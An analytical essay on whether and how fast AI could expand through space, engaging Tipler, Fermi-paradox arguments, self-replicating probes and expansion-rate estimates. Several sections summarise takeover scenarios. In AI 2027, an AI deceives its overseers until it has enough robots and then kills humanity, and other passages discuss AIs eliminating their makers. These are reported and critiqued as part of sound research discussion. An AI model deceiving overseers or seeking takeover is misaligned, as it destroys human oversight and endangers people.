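Critics of the idea that AI will soon spread through space often start from the gap between copying and building. The gap alone contradicts very little, since people who expect such expansion generally accept that a program needs hardware. To say anything about the future, a critic has to add a premise, and the premise depends on which of four conclusions the critic wants to draw:

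- **AI will never spread to other stars.** This requires some step to be impossible with any technology, or everyone who could expand to choose not to.
- **It will happen later than claimed.** Some missing step, such as developing a seed factory, must take longer than the claim allows, however intelligent the AI working on it.
- **It will go slower than claimed.** Mines, factories or flight times must limit the pace once expansion has begun, with no faster substitute.
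- **It will need human cooperation.** The AI must act before robots can do all the work, and the people it depends on must be able to refuse.

A late start to expansion is easy to confuse with slow expansion. If the first seed factory took fifty years to develop but the number of factories then doubled every month, expansion would start late and then be very fast.

The claim that an AI could never spread through space is the hardest version of the argument to defend. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an online essay about unfriendly AI, offers one of the few forms of it that name a physical obstacle. The reader suggests that the smallest industry able to sustain itself away from a living planet may be too massive to fit in a starship, in which case civilisations would spread only as far as they could send spare parts. This extreme form of the imported-parts problem could be true,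 but establishing it would require showing that no seed can be lighter than a certain mass, and published guesses range from 30 grams to hundreds of tonnes.

### Tipler's missing probes

Frank Tipler used self-replicating machines to argue that no other intelligent species exists in our galaxy, extending an argument Michael Hart made in 1975. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Hart calculated that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if any civilization had started spreading, it should have reached us by now. Ellery lists the explanations Hart rejected: interstellar travel is impossible, aliens choose not to explore, they haven't had time, or they came here in the past.

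Tipler's 1980 paper added probes that copy themselves, which makes exploring the galaxy cheap. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a quotation site, he assumes that a communicating species will develop a "self-replicating universal constructor" with roughly human intelligence. He thought people would have one within a century. With the rockets of his day, such a machine could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years, for less than it would cost to run a powerful radio beacon for a few hundred years. Since no such machines are here, Tipler concluded that no such species exists.

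His case for the constructor depends on progress in computing, but better computers don't by themselves provide a constructor. He assumes that the species has computers as advanced as experts expected humans to build within the century, and infers that it also has a machine able to build anything. A letter in The New York Review of Books defending the argument also cites "the current rate of computer development" as a reason to expect intelligent machines.

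However, this mistake hardly damages Tipler's conclusion. He needs a constructor to be possible and at least one species to have built one in the past few billion years. If the work took a million years instead of a century, the probes would still have had time to reach us. His opponents therefore have to argue that expansion never happened, not just that it would be later or slower than he thought.

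In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman questioned whether advanced civilisations would want to build self-replicating probes. According to Ivliev's summary of their reply, probes that replicate without limits could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, so advanced civilisations may avoid building them. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, had already divided his critics' objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. Sagan and Newman's objection is sociological, and it works only if every civilisation shows the same restraint.

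One exception could be enough to fill the galaxy. In 2026 the astronomer David Kipping extended the argument to other galaxies. Under one set of assumptions that Centauri Dreams reports, if one star in 100 quadrillion had launched self-replicating machines at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full of them by now.

Civilisations might also find a safe way to build the probes. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) describes a scheme in which the nearest colonies ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and the project stops if a thousand years pass without a yes. Exploring the galaxy would take about 1,000 generations and 400 billion replicators. Barlow repeats the researcher Keith Wiley's point that a human body goes through far more cell divisions than this, about 10¹⁶ in a lifetime. But some of those divisions lead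 to cancer, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Critics of AI expansion can also use Tipler's argument. If the absence of alien probes shows that nobody built any, the reason could be that there are no aliens or that nobody can build such probes. The absence is therefore evidence that AI will never spread through space, but weak evidence, since rare life would explain it equally well. Probes may also be present but undetected. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler calls the absence of aliens "an undeniable fact", but means only that they aren't obviously present. Ellery notes that a spacecraft has mapped the Moon to a resolution of half a metre without revealing any artefacts, but that nobody has mapped the whole Solar System finely enough to rule out small probes.

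### Digital people and a galaxy-wide civilisation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, made the best-known recent case for a galaxy-wide civilisation in The Most Important Century, a 2021 essay series. He describes "digital people", computer simulations of human minds that could copy themselves and run faster than biological brains. They could live wherever a computer can run, so settling space should be easier for them than for us. He thinks the technology for such a civilisation could arrive this century.

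In a discussion of the essays, one reader objected that people can build von Neumann probes in the digital world but not in the real one, and asked what anyone had learned since von Neumann about whether real ones were feasible. Another reader answered that computers had improved enormously. A robot carrying asteroid rock to a smelter, for example, can fail in almost endless ways, and a programmer once had to anticipate each of them. With neural networks, the robot can recognise what has gone wrong and plan a way around it. The objector accepted this as a fair answer.

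The answer is partly right. Factories on an asteroid would need to handle surprises without a repair crew, and progress in software makes this much more plausible. But the example assumes that a robot and a smelter are already on the asteroid. The reader who gave the example also thought that self-replicating probes were still "many generations of technology away".

Karnofsky argues that even if expansion took 100,000 years to begin, people alive today would still be living at an extraordinary time, just before a civilisation that might last for billions of years. Critics who expect a delay can therefore challenge his view that the technology could come this century, but their objection doesn't affect his larger point about our place in history.

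### Why an AI might want matter and energy

Some critics think that an AI would have no interest in leaving its computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer them in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. People have no instinctive desire for what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig giant pit mines because metal is useful for other things they want. Similarly, an AI that cared only about computation could use matter and energy to build more computers, cool its processors, and launch probes to collect further resources.

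This is a convincing reason to expect that an AI with large ambitions would want physical resources. It weakens the claim that an AI would never expand because it wouldn't be interested, but it doesn't show that the AI could get those resources, or how soon. In the argument's own example, people wanted metal for thousands of years before they could dig mines on that scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately in their book that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would find the means to act on the world. They have to establish much more for this argument than for the one about motive. An AI might want a chip plant from the moment it starts running, but it wouldn't be able to build one any faster unless it also found a better method.

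### The build-up of robots in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, does describe how an AI could expand physically. In the darker of its two endings, the United States lets a superintelligent AI industrialise rapidly, partly for fear of falling behind China. The AI deceives the people in charge until it has enough robots, then kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. It continues building and eventually launches von Neumann probes.

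In the scenario, the AI needs human cooperation, as critics argue. People supply the land, factories and permits because they believe the AI is on their side. It kills them only after robots can replace them, so it avoids destroying the industry that keeps it running, the mistake AI Impacts warned about. A critic would have to argue that people would notice the deception in time, which is a question about oversight, not factories.

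The speed of expansion is more doubtful. One suggestion is that within roughly a year an AI could be making about a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, largely by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière thought that companies run by people might reach five to ten million a year, three years after robots became extremely useful. A superintelligent AI might well outproduce those companies, but it would need a way around the shortage of precision gears.

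Later parts of the scenario require even faster growth. By 2035 the AI has launched trillions of tonnes of material into space. Lifting one trillion tonnes off the Earth would take at least 6 × 10²² joules, or about a hundred years of the world's present energy use. If energy production doubled every year from 2030 to 2035 and all of it went into launches, it would supply less than half of that. Production would have to double about every nine months to supply enough. Launching material from the Moon would take only about a twentieth as much energy per tonne, but the AI would first need a large industry there.

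A forecasting model released in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than its predecessor had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Critics who had predicted a later date could reasonably claim some support from the change. But the revision concerned software research, not how long the scenario's factories would take to build. Someone who believed in 2025 that factories could reach a million robots a month could still believe it, but expect it to happen later.

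### Whether AI would die with its makers

The gap between copying and building is also used to explain why we see no aliens. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle other planets. He argues that AI advances faster than space travel because it can improve itself "almost without physical constraints", while energy and materials limit progress in space travel. A civilisation therefore faces dangerous AI while it is still confined to one planet.

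The term "great filter" comes from the economist Robin Hanson. It refers to whatever prevents almost all lifeless matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation. Garrett estimates that a technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years and puts this into the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation by the length of time a civilisation sends out radio signals. With optimistic values for the other factors, he gets:

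N ≈ 0.01 × L

N is the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy at any time, and L is how many years each one lasts. If L is 100 to 200, N is one or two, which would explain why radio searches have found no civilisations.

An AI that killed its makers, though, would survive them. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) asks why we don't see machines that outlived the species that built them. Hanson had made the same point earlier, in a remark that prompted *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. He said the disaster can't be an unfriendly superintelligence "because that should be visible". Walton adds in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that an AI aggressive enough to wipe out its creators would be unlikely to lose all interest in expanding afterward.

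Garrett's paper describes two kinds of disaster, and the objection applies only to the second. In the first, armies hand decisions to AI and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which destroys both the civilisation and its machines. In the second, a superintelligent AI eliminates people because they use up resources. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that such an AI would still need biological support, and he says a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. On those assumptions, the AI should survive and spread.

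One reply follows from the gap between copying and building. An AI can become dangerous through software alone, long before robots can run its power stations and chip plants. AI Impacts argues that if it killed its makers during that period, it might well fail along with the industry it depended on. In a comment on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), Alexey Turchin objects that an AI could create von Neumann probes before it failed. But an AI able to build those probes would already have a working seed factory, so it would no longer depend on its makers' industry. Turchin's objection is stronger for AIs that become self-sufficient and later fail for some other reason.

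The bigger problem is the number of AIs that would have to fail. Garrett's optimistic values imply that one civilisation arises in the galaxy every hundred years, or 100 million over ten billion years. Each of their AIs would have to perish before launching a successful probe, although many would presumably see the danger and wait until their robots were ready. Dependence on industry could explain why some AIs perish with their makers, but it is hard to believe that it explains all 100 million cases. If civilisations are far rarer than these values suggest, far fewer AIs have to perish, but then AI is no longer the main reason we have detected no other civilisations.

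Walton considers it more plausible that intelligence is rare and humanity is the first species in the galaxy to reach this point. In that case, we can infer almost nothing about what our own AI will do from the lack of any sign of aliens.

A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* raised another objection, that alien AIs might expand so fast that nobody sees them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, machines crossing the galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from their departure. At 10%, they would arrive 900,000 years after it, leaving astronomers plenty of time to notice. The objection therefore depends on expansion at close to the speed of light, and on some way to stop probes moving that fast. Another reader added that if such expansions were common, they would have taken most planets long ago, and few civilisations would arise as late as ours and still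 see no sign of aliens.

### Whether a rational AI would choose to expand

The astrophysicist Sergei Popov suggested in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026 that AI might make civilisations less likely to expand. As Ivliev summarises the argument, civilisations hand more of their large decisions to AI as they become too complex for people to manage. If the desire to fill the galaxy comes mainly from prestige or romance, a rational AI would see no point in it. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, arguing that machines need not be aggressive or expansionist because they do not evolve by natural selection.

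Walton replies that machines would find it hard to avoid natural selection over galactic distances. Signals between distant groups would take thousands of years, so the groups could not stay identical, and those that copied themselves more would become more common. This seems right once machines are replicating in many star systems, but selection can't explain how they start replicating, because it acts only on things that already replicate.

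Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might reject a galactic empire, but thinks that it would still want backups. Anything confined to one star system could be lost to war, an accident or a disaster involving the star. He expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes that hibernate for long periods, use little energy and carry archives or genetic material. An AI should send them if:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backups elsewhere, V is how much the civilisation values its long-term survival, and c is the share of its energy budget that backups would use. Ivliev argues that c is tiny for a civilisation with automated industry in space, so almost any concern for survival is enough to justify them.

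The inequality leaves out the chance that a backup works. If q is that chance, the condition becomes p × q × V > c. A probe that can't make its own spare parts will eventually stop working, so for a backup meant to last, q could be close to zero however cheap the launch is. A simple archive could remain intact without any industry, but somebody would have to find it. Ivliev's cost estimate covers the energy to launch a 10-kilogram probe but not the work of developing one that can build things. His argument therefore applies only after such a probe has been developed, as he says. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point and stresses that nobody can predict the date with confidence.

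Popov's idea has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's when applied to aliens, since a single civilisation with different values could fill the galaxy. It is more plausible for Earth, where a small number of AI systems might decide whether to expand. But their goals would come from their training and instructions, and being rational would not by itself make them cautious or content to stay on Earth.

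A civilisation might also want to expand but be unable to sustain it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent civilisation. On their account, civilisations that grow too fast collapse, and the rest grow slowly or not at all. If so, endless doubling would be ruled out, but slow expansion could still cover the galaxy if it lasted long enough.

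### How much a century matters

A hundred-year delay would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong, but it would lengthen a ten-million-year journey across the galaxy by only 0.001%.

Similarly, growth rates matter less over long periods. In ten years, an industry that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows only 32-fold. That difference could easily determine whether anyone can launch a starship by then. Growing a trillionfold takes about 40 doublings, or 40 years at the faster rate and 80 at the slower one, and a 40-year difference is negligible over millions of years.

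Barlow gives a formula for how fast a wave of probes advances when each one stops to build more:

wave speed = h / (T + h/v)

Barlow assumes stops 100 light-years apart and probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light, so each flight takes 10,000 years. If the probes spend 1,000 years building at each stop, the expansion moves at ten-elevenths of their speed and crosses 100,000 light-years in 11 million years. The crossing would take about 10 million years if building took only one year, and 15 million if it took 5,000. Even errors this large in the building time would change the total by less than half.

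"Fast" can also mean fast compared with people. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which uses simulations to estimate how common AI is in the universe, suggests that AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than the biological species that created it, but describes that discussion as speculative. Even if it is correct, an AI that spreads a thousand times faster than people might still need millions of years, so it doesn't follow that an AI will leave the Solar System by the 2030s.

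Even over long periods, a delay matters if the civilisation might not survive it. Garrett estimates that civilisations last 100 to 200 years, and Ivliev thinks that automated industry in space is 50 to 200 years away. If both are right, an extra century could mean that the civilisation ends before its first probe is ready, even though the delay is tiny compared with the age of the galaxy.

### Assumptions on both sides

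Defenders of rapid expansion often say that critics judge a superintelligent AI by present technology. One reader of Walton's essay argued that if an AI could exterminate humanity in a second with tiny robots, it could certainly reach the Moon, as people did decades ago. The reader added that they would no longer fear the AI if it couldn't colonise space.

The charge is fair against anyone who treats the current design of chip plants as permanent. But the reader's example assumes the AI has the tiny robots, which are at least as hard to explain as the spacecraft. An AI could also be dangerous without them. Garrett gives the example of an engineered virus, which multiplies inside existing cells. Building an industry on an asteroid is much harder, so an AI might be able to kill everyone but not to colonise anything.

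Critics such as Marinko reply that defenders assume the missing step. A reader of Centauri Dreams added that saying the plan would work with an advanced enough probe doesn't help, because nobody knows whether such a probe is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg at least defend their assumption, by pointing to acorns and other natural things that copy themselves.

Barlow explicitly assumes that people could have two new technologies within a few hundred years: engines that reach 1% of the speed of light, and "an AI system" that can replicate itself from the resources of most star systems. The term "AI system" is misleading because most of the system is machinery. It includes robots that explore and gather materials, an assembler that refines those materials into components, and a large factory that makes more robots and assemblers.

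Barlow wrote in 2012 that progress in AI had been far slower than early optimists expected. He also thought his probes would need great skill at a narrow range of tasks, but not human-level initiative and judgement. AI has since advanced enormously and may already be close to what he had in mind for the controller, but nobody has built the assembler. For a journey of ten million years, Barlow can leave the assembler to engineers of the next few centuries. Someone who expects probes to leave within ten years needs a design and a testing schedule for it now.
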